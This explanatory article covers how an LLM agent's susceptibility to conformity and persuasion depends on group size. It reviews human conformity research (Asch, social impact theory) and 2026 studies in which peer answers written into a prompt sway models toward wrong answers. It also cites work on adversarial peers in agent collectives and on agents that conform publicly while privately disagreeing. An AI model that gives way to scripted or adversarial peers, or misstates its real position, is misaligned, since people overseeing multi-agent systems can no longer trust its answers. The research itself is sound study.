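# How an AI agent's susceptibility to persuasion depends on the size of its group

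## What does it mean for persuasion to depend on group size?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce the words likely to come next. An LLM agent is an LLM that acts or answers on its own behalf in an exchange with people or other agents. Developers combine agents so that they can check one another's work, debate a question or split up a large job. In each case, what one agent writes can change another's answer. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence among people for decades, and group size was one of the first things they varied. The question for LLM agents is whether members of larger groups are easier to persuade, harder to persuade, or neither.

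The answer matters in practice because agents already run together in large numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### How a group reaches an agent

An LLM agent receives messages from other agents as text in its prompt, the input from which the model produces its reply. This text can be very short. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a model gets a multiple-choice question, then seven lines of the form "Participant 1: C", then an instruction to give its own answer. The model under test is the target, and the participants whose answers might influence it are the sources.

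The target was the only model running in these trials. The researchers wrote the seven answers beforehand, and they argue that this makes little difference to the target because a language model has "no native notion of another agent". Software that connects live agents also copies their output into the target's prompt, so a live peer that answers C and a scripted one produce the same line of text. However, scripting does prevent the peers from influencing each other.

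For the target, then, the size of the group is the number of peers that appear in its prompt. An agent in a population of a thousand may see only one message, and a researcher can present a single model with fifty opponents by adding fifty lines to its prompt. Showing more peers also makes the prompt longer and more repetitive, which complicates the measurements.

### Susceptibility, conformity and persuasion

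Susceptibility is the rise in the probability that a target adopts a position because others hold or argue for it, compared with its answer when alone:

susceptibility = P(target adopts X after seeing the others) − P(target adopts X alone)

Suppose a model answers C on 5% of attempts when alone and on 35% after seven peers have answered C. Its susceptibility in that setting is the difference, 30 percentage points. A second model that answers C 90% of the time alone and 92% after seeing the same peer answers agrees with its peers far more often, but its susceptibility is only 2 percentage points.

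The subtraction matters because models also change their answers when nobody disagrees with them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran groups of five GPT-4o agents on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, on which the agents disagreed. In 37% of the agent-question pairs, the agent changed its answer without any information about its peers. In 29.3% of the remaining pairs, the agent switched to a peer's answer once it saw what its peers had chosen. A study without this control would have counted both kinds of change as social influence.

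Other researchers deal with the baseline by choosing their questions. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave models simple visual tasks and kept only images that the model judged correctly with certainty when alone. The second term of the formula is then zero, so susceptibility equals the probability of a wrong answer under pressure. Soffer and colleagues kept questions that the model had answered correctly once, and counted a switch only if the model chose the same wrong letter as the majority. This filter is looser, because a model that guesses will get some questions right by luck and may later switch to the majority's letter largely by chance. In their data, the combinations of model and task with the highest conformity had a median unaided accuracy of 48.5%, against 69.0% for the rest, which is as consistent with lucky guesses as with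 real uncertainty.

A stricter comparison repeats an answer without attributing it to peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), the model answers once and then reads "The answer is X" six times, under a heading that names no person, group or majority. The paper finds that most conformity occurs even without a speaker. This complicates the study of group size because six peers who agree also put the same assertion into the prompt six times, so an effect that grows with the number of peers may partly be due to repetition. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) uses a plain request to reconsider as its control, which accounts for the model's tendency to change its answer when asked again, but not for the effect of repetition.

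Conformity means moving to the answer others give, whether or not they offer arguments. Persuasion is a change of position caused by what others say or, in the narrow sense, by their arguments. If seven peers each give only the letter of an answer, without an argument, any influence they have is conformity. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into their design. One agent makes a final decision after hearing its peers, and the researchers vary the number of adversaries separately from the length and style of the arguments.

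Ordinary exchanges between agents combine arguments with votes. A peer that writes a paragraph of reasoning ending in "so the answer is C" delivers both. To separate them, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) splits each incoming message into its stated answer and its reasoning, and makes the target answer immediately, before it writes any reasoning of its own. This separation matters for group size because a tenth vote for C only adds to the count, while a tenth argument for C may repeat the previous nine or make a new point. The two kinds of influence may therefore grow at different rates.

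An agent can also conform to a group because it treats other people's answers as evidence, which psychologists call informational conformity, or in order to fit in, which they call normative conformity. Bellina and colleagues tested for normative conformity by telling models either that their answer would stay private or that the other participants would see it. Most models conformed more when told that others would see their answer. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed the position under discussion. They still tended to conform in conversation, and their private estimates of the opposition were 14 to 38 percentage points too low, depending on the model. A public answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent's position has changed, and measured susceptibility can depend on whether a study records public or private answers.

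High susceptibility is not always a defect, because the peers may be right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) points out that a model facing a unanimous group has only its own answer and theirs to go on, so an instruction to favor its own answer makes it reject correct peers along with mistaken ones.

### Four quantities that go by the name of group size

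Take a target that sees four peers, three of whom oppose it. Now enlarge the group to twelve peers. The enlargement can go in at least two ways:

| Peers the target sees | Opposing peers (count) | Opposing share | Whole group, including the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 25% | 13 |
| 12 | 9 | 75% | 13 |

If only the number of opponents matters, the target should give way equally often when 3 of 4 other members oppose it and when 3 of 12 do, and more often when 9 of 12 do. If only their share matters, 3 of 4 and 9 of 12 should have the same effect, and 3 of 12 should have less. The effect of growing a group from five to thirteen members, including the target, therefore depends on how many of the added members are opponents.

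The three quantities in the table can't be varied independently. If k is the number of opposing peers and n is the total number of peers the target sees, the opposing share is k/n, so no experiment can change one of the three and leave the other two alone. Going from 3 of 4 to 9 of 12 keeps the share fixed but triples both the number of opponents and the total number of peers. Going from 3 of 12 to 9 of 12 keeps the total fixed but raises both the number of opponents and their share. Every comparison between groups of different sizes therefore has to hold some quantity constant or divide by one. This choice is called the comparison's normalization, and it can determine whether size appears to matter at all.

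Published studies add to the confusion by using N for different things. Bellina and colleagues use it for the number of confederates, the scripted participants who answer before the target. Soffer and colleagues also use it for peers, so their N = 7 means a group of eight. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) uses N for the whole population, so the target sees the other N − 1 members.

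Group size can affect both how often an agent gives way to unanimous opponents and how sharply its choice responds to the balance between two opinions. Bellina and colleagues measured the first in visual tasks. They added opponents to a unanimous group, so the opposing share stayed at 100%, and most models gave the wrong answer more and more often as N rose to ten. De Marzo and colleagues measured the second in populations of different sizes, and in most models the tendency to follow the majority weakened as N became large. These results may not contradict each other, because the same agent could give way more often to ten unanimous opponents than to three and also react less sharply to a 60–40 split among 500 agents than among 20.

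Experiments can at least vary the mix of opinions separately from the number of peers listed in the prompt. Bellina and colleagues varied both the proportion of wrong answers and the number of participants. Soffer and colleagues kept the number of peers at seven and had between one and five of them give the correct answer, which reduced the opposition from six peers (86%) to two (29%). This keeps the prompt from growing longer as the opposition changes, but the number and share of opposing peers still fall together.

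Group size can also mean the number of targets that one source addresses. According to social impact theory, an account of influence among people, adding sources increases the pressure on a target, while pressure from outside a group is divided among its members (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979, *Many Hands Make Light the Work*). This division may not occur among LLM agents. A message copied into a hundred prompts is the same text in each, and unless the prompt mentions the other recipients, the target cannot tell that it shares the pressure. The message still reaches more agents as the group grows. If it raises each agent's probability of switching by ten percentage points, it wins over ten agents in a hundred on average, though none is easier to persuade than it would be alone with the source.

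### What an agent sees and how many agents exist

Exposure is the set of answers or messages that reach a target. It may or may not grow with the population. It does grow in the simulations by De Marzo and colleagues. Each time an agent updates its opinion, its prompt lists every other agent under a random name, with the opinion that agent currently supports. The list has 49 lines in a population of 50 and 999 in a population of 1,000.

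*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) used the opposite arrangement. Two agents meet at random, each picks one of two words, and both score points if the words match. An agent's prompt contains at most its last five encounters and doesn't describe the population. Each encounter has four possible outcomes (two words for the agent, two for its partner), so an agent can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different histories. For each history, the researchers read off the model's probability of choosing each word, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of any size.

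In the design of Flint and colleagues, an agent in a group of 24 draws on the same 1,365 entries as an agent in a group of 10,000. Adding agents therefore cannot change how an agent responds to a given history, only which histories occur and how often. In the design of De Marzo and colleagues, every agent sees the full list, so adding agents changes the prompt and may change the response. Of the two designs, only the second can test whether susceptibility depends on N, because the first rules this out from the start.

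### One agent's susceptibility and the group's outcome

Yet group outcomes in the word game do change with N. This is possible because susceptibility is a property of a single target in a given situation, while outcomes such as a vote, a consensus or the winning word are properties of the group.

A group's decision can become more predictable as the group grows even when each agent's susceptibility to persuasion is zero. If every agent independently chooses option A with probability 0.6 and the majority decides, a group of three picks A about 65% of the time and a group of 101 picks it about 98% of the time.

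Agents can also persuade each other often with little change in the result. Hao and colleagues recorded switches toward peers' answers that included corrections, new errors and moves from one wrong answer to another. When the researchers made agents adopt peers' answers less often, good and bad adoptions both fell, and the researchers detected no gain in accuracy.

When agents interact repeatedly, those that have been persuaded can influence others in turn. A slight increase in each agent's susceptibility can then tip a whole population, or its effect can disappear if a large majority already held the opposite opinion. For this reason, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how one agent's choice varies with the balance of opinion around it, then infers where a population of such agents will end up. The final tally alone isn't enough to infer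 how susceptible each agent was. If groups of 100 reach consensus more often than groups of 10, their members may be easier to persuade, or they may have seen different things along the way.

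## How does group size affect conformity among people?

In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, measured how easily a group sways one person. This required peers whose answers stayed fixed whatever that person did, so he gave everyone else in the group a script. Most later research on group size and conformity starts from his results.

### Asch's line experiments

In Asch's experiment, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), seven to nine male college students sit in a classroom and look at two cards. One card shows a single vertical line. The other shows three lines, one of the same length and two that differ from it by at least three quarters of an inch. The students say in turn which line matches. All but one are confederates of the experimenter, and the real participant sits near the end, so he hears most of the others answer first. On 12 of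 the 18 rounds, the confederates all name the same wrong line.

People who do Asch's line-matching task without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time, so their error rate under pressure is a close measure of susceptibility. The 123 participants in Asch's main series chose the majority's wrong line in 36.8% of their answers. About a quarter of the participants never gave in, while some gave in nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, some of those who gave in said they had decided that the majority must be right, and others said they had not wanted to spoil the results.

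Asch then varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

Nearly all of the increase in conformity comes with the second and third opponents. Asch concluded that three people who agree already seem representative of what anyone would see, so adding more has little effect.

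The plateau in conformity is less certain than the rise before it. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found that Asch's publications give different group sizes. The 1951 report lists majorities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16. A 1952 reprint changes the largest from 16 to "10–15", and the 1955 article has results for seven and nine opponents but none for eight. The samples were also small. The 1951 report covers 144 people, 50 of whom faced eight opponents, which leaves at most 94 for all the other conditions. The increase in conformity between one and three opponents is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the dip at 15 may well be chance.

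A single ally changed the results far more than several extra opponents did. Asch found that when one other person in the room answered correctly, participants made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Neither the number nor the share of opponents explains a drop this large. If one of seven opponents becomes an ally, the number of opponents falls from seven to six, a change that made almost no difference in the table above. The opposing share falls from 100% to 86%, which would reduce errors by only about a seventh if errors were proportional to the share.

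Asch also planted dissenters who chose a different wrong line from the majority, and they reduced conformity too. Participants' errors fell to 9% when the dissenter's line was further off than the majority's, but the majority's effect fell by only about a third when the dissenter's line was closer to the correct one. Results from unanimous groups are therefore a poor guide to how people behave in divided groups.

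Participants also seem to have responded to how the group became unanimous, not only to its size. In one variant, the ally joined the majority after six rounds, and participants' errors rose to about the level found with a unanimous majority throughout. In another, the ally left the room for an appointment, and errors rose less. The participant then faced a unanimous group in both variants. The first group had one more opponent, but that should hardly matter at these group sizes.

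### Later experiments that found no plateau

Harold Gerard, Roland Wilhelmy and Edward Conolley (1968) gave 154 students the same kind of task with one to seven opponents, and conformity kept rising beyond three. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, reanalyzed the averages for the seven group sizes. A straight line accounted for 61% of the variation among them. A square-root curve did better, at 80%:

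wrong answers (%) = 14 × √k

Here k is the number of opponents. The curve gives 14% for one opponent, 28% for four and 37% for seven.

This experiment also differed from Asch's in its method. The students sat in separate booths, saw false reports of what the others had answered, and believed that their own answers would stay private. Bond noticed that all the participants in the even-numbered group sizes were boys and all those in the odd-numbered sizes were girls. This alternation can't produce a steady rise in conformity from one opponent to seven, but it could easily distort the shape of a curve based on seven points.

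A field study gave stronger evidence that conformity grows with group size. Latane and Davis asked students on a university campus to sign a questionnaire about the quality of local newspapers, with one column for "Yes" signatures and one for "No". In the main conditions, one column already held 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 signatures and the other was empty. The study had 1,008 participants and 4,032 responses. Latane and Wolf report that 68% of people signed on the side that already had signatures. The researchers had put the signatures on each side equally often, so 50% would have done so if the signatures had no influence.

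In these figures, susceptibility is 18 percentage points when measured as a difference in probability. Latane and Wolf instead divide those 18 points by the 50% of people who would otherwise have chosen the other side, and report that 36% of them were swayed. On this second scale, a single signature swayed 20%, and the percentage grew approximately as 24 × k^0.38 for k signatures, up to 12.

*Group Size Effects on Conformity* (Stang, 1976) found a plateau in a similar setting. Student experimenters showed 300 people a petition with 0, 4, 8 or 12 signatures. The probability of signing rose between 0 and 4 signatures and then leveled off. Based on the curve from the newspaper study, it should have risen by about ten more percentage points between 4 and 12 signatures. If the 300 people were split evenly, each condition had only about 75, so chance could have hidden a rise of that size.

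People also copy crowds when no one asks them to. In 1969 Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz had groups of 1 to 15 people stop in a New York street and stare up at a window. Larger groups made more passers-by look up, although each extra person added less. *What are you looking at?* (Yong, 2012) describes a modern version in Oxford, in which Andrew Gallup, Iain Couzin and colleagues tracked pedestrians with cameras. On average, 27% of passers-by looked where the actors were looking. The proportion rose with the number of actors, without a tipping point, and leveled off well below 100%.

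Pressure to agree may have little to do with why passers-by look up when a crowd does. In Oxford, people walking toward the actors, who could therefore see them, were about half as likely to look up as people behind or beside the actors. A larger crowd is also easier to notice. If each actor had an independent 20% chance of catching a passer-by's attention, one actor would catch 20% of passers-by, two would catch 36% and ten would catch 89%. Each added actor contributes less because more passers-by are already looking. A curve that flattens as the group grows is therefore weak evidence for any particular theory of influence.

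### Social impact theory

Latane published the general statement of social impact theory in 1981. The theory covers any change in a person that results from the presence or actions of others, from conformity to stage fright and restaurant tips. The impact on a target depends on three properties of the sources: their strength (such as status or ability), their immediacy (closeness in space or time) and their number. Latane multiplies them:

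impact = f(strength × immediacy × number)

Because the factors multiply, an extra source adds more when the sources are powerful or close than when they are weak or far away. If strength and immediacy stay constant, the theory reduces to a power law:

impact = s × k^t, with t below 1

The constant s is the impact of a single source, and the exponent t determines how quickly the gains shrink. With t = 0.5 and s = 1, the numbers are as follows:

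| Sources (k) | Total impact | Gain from the last source | Impact per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Ten sources have about three times the total impact of one, so each has on average about a third of the impact it would have alone. Two people could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same curve about whether larger groups are more persuasive, if one measures total impact and the other measures impact per source.

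Latane and Wolf report exponents of 0.5 for the students in booths and 0.38 for the newspaper questionnaire. They found the closest fit in a study of first impressions. Participants read one-word descriptions of a person, each from a different acquaintance, and rated how much they expected to like that person. When the descriptions were all positive or all negative, the ratings shifted in proportion to the number of acquaintances raised to the power 0.49, and this curve accounted for 99% of the variation among the average ratings. However, each additional acquaintance supplied a description that could contain new information, whereas an additional opponent in the line task only repeats an answer.

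For a divided group, the theory calculates each camp's impact separately and subtracts the smaller from the larger. With t = 0.5, seven opponents have an impact of √7 = 2.65, while six opponents and one ally have a net impact of √6 − √1 = 1.45. The theory therefore predicts that Asch's ally would produce a reduction of 45%. The reported reductions are well above this. Asch's 1955 article gives 75%, and the figures that Latane and Wolf take from an earlier account of his, a fall from 33% to 13%, amount to 61%.

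The theory also fits Asch's data poorly for the smallest majorities. Under a power law with t below 1, the first source always has the greatest effect, yet Asch's first opponent had almost none. Latane and Wolf acknowledge this and suggest that his students trusted their eyes so much that the first two opponents only brought them to a threshold, past which they began to yield. That is plausible for such an easy task, and a threshold could also help to explain the effect of an ally. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because a power law of impact with an adjustable threshold can produce almost any rising curve.

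Some psychologists doubted that a minority gains influence as it grows. Serge Moscovici and Claude Faucheux argued that a lone dissenter can be more persuasive than several, because one person is more consistent than a group. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (1977) tested this by placing one to four confederates, who called blue slides "blue-green", among six real participants. Three confederates had more influence than one or two, and four had no more influence than three. But the participants answered aloud, so anyone who agreed with the confederates enlarged the minority that the others then heard.

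### When several people share the pressure

Social impact theory expresses the division of outside pressure as a second power law. For n people who stand together, the impact on each is

impact per target = s × n^(−t)

With t = 0.5, each member of a group of four feels half the impact that a lone target would feel, and each member of a group of ten feels about 32% of it. The total impact still grows with group size, and for the group of ten it is about 3.2 times the impact on a lone target. A speaker would therefore influence each listener less in a larger audience but have more influence in total.

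When one group tries to influence another, both laws apply, so the impact on each member of the target group rises with the size of the opposing group and falls with the size of the member's own. If the two laws' exponents are equal in magnitude, the impact depends only on the ratio of the two group sizes. For example, ten people pressing a group of five would have the same impact on each member as two people pressing one person.

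Whether to subtract or divide depends on how the target sees the situation. In a 1969 experiment by Moscovici and colleagues, two confederates called blue slides green in front of six real participants. Latane and Wolf point out that a participant could see himself as independent, with five people answering "blue" on one side and two answering "green" on the other. Subtraction with t = 0.5 then gives √5 − √2 = 0.82, a net pull toward "blue". He could also see himself as one of six people sharing pressure from the two confederates, in which case division gives √2/√6 = 0.58, a pull toward "green". The formulas don't determine which view a participant will adopt.

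The evidence for division comes largely from behavior other than changes of opinion. Latane and colleagues asked people to clap and shout as hard as they could, and found that each person made less effort in a group than alone, even after allowing for poor coordination. Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Jackson (1990) studied something closer to persuasion. They told visitors in a zoo's birdhouse not to lean on a railing, and visitors in larger groups, of up to six people, were less likely to comply. But the visitors had chosen their own companions, so the larger groups may have differed in other ways.

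### Rival curves

Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod (1984) objected that the power law has no upper limit. The objection is easy to check with the fitted formulas: 14 × √k exceeds 100% at 52 opponents, and an error rate cannot. Their social influence model replaces it with an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens at a ceiling c:

impact = c × exp(−4 × exp(−k^1.175))

As k grows, the inner exponential shrinks toward zero and the impact approaches c. Their published exponent is 1.75, but Bond found that 1.175 reproduces their results better and suspects a misprint.

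Brian Mullen (1983) explained the effect of group size through self-attention. In his account, a person who is outnumbered stands out, becomes more self-conscious and tries harder to meet the standard that the others set. He measured how outnumbered a person is by dividing the size of the other subgroup by the size of the whole group. For one person facing k opponents, impact is therefore proportional to k/(k + 1).

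Whether the size of a unanimous majority should matter depends on whether the target is counted as part of the group. Suppose conformity is proportional to the opposing share of the group. If the share counts only the peers whom the target sees, a unanimous majority always has a share of 100%, so adding opponents should make no difference. If the share also counts the target, one opponent makes up 50% of the group, three make up 75% and nine make up 90%. This gives Mullen's curve, which rises at first and then flattens.

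Garold Stasser and James Davis (1981) arrived at the same ratio from a theory of group discussion. They proposed that private confidence follows the ratio and that public changes of opinion follow its square. They reasoned that a person must first take in the majority's message and then yield to it, and that each step becomes more likely as the majority's share grows.

Bond chose constants that make these curves roughly agree at three opponents. With the same constants, they predict the following percentages of wrong answers, next to those that Asch observed:

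| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed by Asch | 4 | 14 | 32 | 35 | 37 | 31 |
| Power law (Latane) | 20 | 28 | 33 | 38 | 49 | 70 |
| S-shaped curve (Tanford and Penrod) | 8 | 22 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| Ratio (Mullen) | 22 | 29 | 33 | 35 | 39 | 41 |
| Squared ratio (Stasser and Davis) | 15 | 26 | 33 | 38 | 45 | 52 |

The S-shaped curve comes closest to Asch's results for both the smallest and largest groups. It fits the newspaper questionnaire less well, in which the first signature had more effect than any later one and the influence was still growing at 12 signatures.

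### Why the data have not settled the dispute

Each camp's analysis supported its own model. Latane and Wolf's favored the power law, Mullen's review of 12 studies favored the ratio, and Tanford and Penrod's review favored the S-shaped curve. Bond criticized the two reviews for pooling very different situations. Mullen's, for example, included studies of people joining queues and of people staring where a crowd was staring.

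Bond therefore restricted his meta-analysis to Asch's line task with one participant against a unanimous majority. He found 125 such studies in 62 reports. For each, he measured the effect as the difference in errors, in standard deviations, between people under pressure and people in a control condition. The average was 0.89, which is large. He also adjusted for gender, culture and the date of the study, among other things. The date could matter because *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) had found that conformity in American studies had declined since the 1950s.

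The effect of adding one more opponent turned out to depend on the setting. The figures below are in standard deviations and leave out studies with a single opponent:

| | Public answers | Private answers |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face with the majority | +0.057 (79 studies) | −0.141 (4 studies) |
| In separate booths | +0.034 (28 studies) | +0.088 (10 studies) |

When participants answered in public, group size had little effect. Ten more opponents would increase conformity by about half a standard deviation face to face, and by less in booths. When participants answered privately in booths, the effect was larger and negative, meaning that people conformed less as the group grew. This negative effect rests on four studies, but Bond offers two explanations for it. A large group that is unanimously wrong may arouse suspicion, and people under strong pressure may resist it in private while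 they go along in public.

None of the proposed curves fitted significantly better than a straight line. Among the 79 studies with public, face-to-face answers, a straight line accounted for 8.6% of the variation in results, the power law for 7.8%, Mullen's ratio for 6.2% and the S-shaped curve for 2.2%. The number of opponents therefore left most of the variation between studies unexplained. When Bond added the two studies in this setting with a single opponent, all four figures rose to between 10% and 12%. The curves bend most sharply between zero and two opponents, so they are hard to distinguish from a straight line when every study has at least two.

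Very few studies have tested large groups, where the predictions diverge again. Nearly two thirds of the 125 studies Bond reviewed used four opponents or fewer, and only Asch had used more than nine. Three was the most common number, because many researchers had accepted Asch's claim that three was enough.

An experiment could distinguish between the curves by randomly assigning people to face 1, 3 or 15 opponents on the same task. Under the S-shaped curve, errors should nearly quadruple from 1 to 3 opponents and increase little from 3 to 15. Under the power law, they should increase by about two thirds and then double. Mullen's ratio and the S-shaped curve would still be hard to tell apart at 15 opponents, where they predict error rates of 41% and 33%. A reliable test of that difference would probably need several hundred participants in the largest groups. Adding rounds is a poor substitute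 for adding people, because each person tends to answer similarly from round to round.

Divided groups would provide another test. If people respond in proportion to the share of peers who hold a view, 3 of 4 peers should have the same influence as 9 of 12. Social impact theory with t = 0.5 instead predicts a net impact of √3 − √1 = 0.73 in the smaller group and √9 − √3 = 1.27 in the larger, which is 73% higher. If influence depends on unanimity, as Asch believed, the majority should be weak in both groups.

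Such data are scarce partly because a face-to-face test with 15 opponents requires 15 trained confederates for every participant. Tests of AI agents avoid this constraint when the peers are just text in the agent's prompt. Testing people in booths is cheaper than testing them face to face, but it may change the kind of influence the group has. In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard predicted that the desire to meet other people's expectations would have less effect on people who believe that nobody can identify their answers.

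Larger samples might still not yield a single curve of group size and conformity. Jennifer Campbell and Patricia Fairey (1989) argued that when people use others as a source of information, the first opponent should matter most, because later ones largely repeat what the first has said. When people want to avoid standing out, the second and third should matter more, because disagreeing with one person is common. In their dot-estimation experiment, the first opponent had the greater effect when participants had a poor view of the dots and the majority's answer was only slightly off. Going from one opponent to three had the greater effect when participants had a good view and the answer was far off.

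It is also unclear what counts as one source. David Wilder (1977) found that people were less influenced by a set of opinions when he described the people who held them as members of a discussion group than when he described the same number of people as unconnected individuals, although in both cases they had formed their opinions before any discussion. Ten people who seem to belong together may therefore have less influence than ten who seem unconnected, and a formula based only on the number of people, k, cannot represent this difference.

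## Does an AI agent give way more often as more peers disagree with it?

Researchers have adapted Asch's experiment to language models by writing the answers of disagreeing peers, without any reasons, into the prompt. On average, models give way more often as the number of unanimous peers rises from one to about five. Beyond that, some models give way even more often, others level off, and at least one recent model gives way less often.

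### Unanimous opponents in visual tasks

Bellina and colleagues came closest to Asch's original design. They tested 12 open models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families. All of them accept images and have between 3 and 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Each image shows a reference item and two candidates, A and B. Depending on the task, the model must pick the candidate that matches the reference in line length, the color of a square, or the number of dots in a box. For each model and task, the researchers generated 100 images that the model judged correctly and with certainty when alone. Two of the smaller Qwen models couldn't meet this standard for lines or dots, so the researchers tested them only on color.

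The prompt then reports the replies of up to ten earlier participants, who all name the wrong item in neutral phrases such as "I'm going with B". The model has to answer with a single letter, so the researchers could read the probabilities of A and B directly and detect small changes that would not show in a single answer.

Every model became more likely to answer wrongly as more peers disagreed with it. In most models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising up to ten disagreeing peers, and in some it came close to 100%. In a few of the larger models, it leveled off at three or four, as it did for Asch's participants. For Qwen2.5 32B, the curves for the three tasks nearly coincided, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the task.

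Harder images raised conformity. In the color task, the researchers set ten levels of difficulty by moving the wrong color closer to the reference. They summarized each conformity curve by the area under it, which is larger when a model gives way more often across the range of group sizes. For Qwen2.5 32B, difficulty and conformity had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean that every step up in difficulty brought more conformity. The model had judged even the hardest of these images correctly with certainty when alone, so perfect accuracy when alone is a poor guide to how easily a group can sway a model.

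Bellina and colleagues also report that a model's confidence made no consistent difference, but their measure of confidence is questionable. They used the logit of the correct answer, which is a raw score that the model computes before converting scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so if the scores for answers A and B both rise by five, the model is no more confident. The gap between the two scores would be a better measure, and it might predict conformity even though the single score does not.

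### Models released in 2026

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google.

Each model had to fill in the blank in ten sentences, such as one saying that a gallery with free entry was "almost ______ on Saturday afternoon". It first filled in each blank 100 times in its own words, which showed the researchers which words it used and how often. They then wrote multiple-choice questions around pairs of words. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after 1, 2, 5 or 10 "participants" had all picked the word that it chose less often. Its susceptibility is the increase in how often it picked that word.

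Susceptibility depended heavily on which word the peers picked. These are the averages across models with ten peers, when the alternative was the model's own favorite word:

| The peers' word | Rise in the model's use of it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used when alone | 49 points |
| A word it never used, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never used, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
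| A word it never used, with a different meaning | 0 points |

GPT-6 Sol never switched from "empty" when ten peers called the gallery almost "full". In the visual tasks, by contrast, some models adopted plainly wrong answers nearly every time. The tasks differ as much as the models do, so this contrast isn't evidence that newer models resist groups better. Accepting a near-synonym is also not a real mistake.

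For words that the model often used itself, a single peer produced an average rise of 22 points. Between five and ten peers, the average changed by less than three points for every type of question. The power law in social impact theory would not level off this abruptly. A power law that gives 22 points at one peer and is within three points of 49 at five would reach at least 63 at ten.

Conformity levels off partly because it can't rise above 100%. GPT-6 Sol chose "confusing" over "complicated" 39% of the time when alone and 100% of the time with five peers, so adding five more couldn't raise the rate. But this limit can't explain why GPT-6 Sol often conformed less with ten peers than with five. The table gives the percentage of its answers that matched the peers' word in four questions where it never chose that word when alone.

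| Its own word | The peers' word | 1 peer | 2 peers | 5 peers | 10 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dread | anxiety | 22 | 66 | 96 | 68 |
| composed | collected | 0 | 13 | 60 | 10 |
| wanton | indiscriminate | 5 | 64 | 49 | 29 |
| corroded | decayed | 9 | 21 | 41 | 68 |

Each figure is based on 100 answers, so a fall from 60% to 10% is far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Sol's average also fell when the number of peers rose from five to ten, for every type of question on which it conformed appreciably. One possible explanation is that models treat ten identical answers as contrived, much as Bond suspected that large unanimous groups make people wary, but nobody has tested this.

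The six models also differed in how much their peers influenced them. When ten peers had chosen a word that a model often used itself, the average increase in how often the model chose it ranged from 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On one question, a model moved away from the group. It chose "deserted" 43% of the time when alone and only 2% of the time after five peers had chosen it.

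In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to their peers also varied widely between models. It was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 39% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. The Llama model had a different prompt format, which may account for some of the gap.

### More peers or more repetition?

In the experiments so far, each added opponent also repeats the same answer in the prompt, so the agent may give way more often partly because of the repetition.

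Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, avoided the problem by stating the size of the group as a number. They added one sentence to the end of the prompt, stating that 1, 3, 5 or 9 friends, experts or other LLMs all gave the same answer. Going from three experts to nine changes only the digit, without repeating the answer. They used 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections, and the group was right about half the time. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1.

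Conformity still rose with group size, so repetition can't be the whole explanation, but the effect was modest. In the regression, the coefficient on the logarithm of group size is 0.155. With natural logarithms, going from one source to nine multiplies the odds of conforming by 9^0.155, or about 1.4. Describing the sources as experts instead of other LLMs multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Both multipliers are rough because the regression also includes interactions between these factors.

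The table compares how often the models answered wrongly alone and after a group of nine had given the wrong answer. The first column gives the range across the four models, and the other two give averages.

| Questions | Alone | Nine other LLMs | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgment | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

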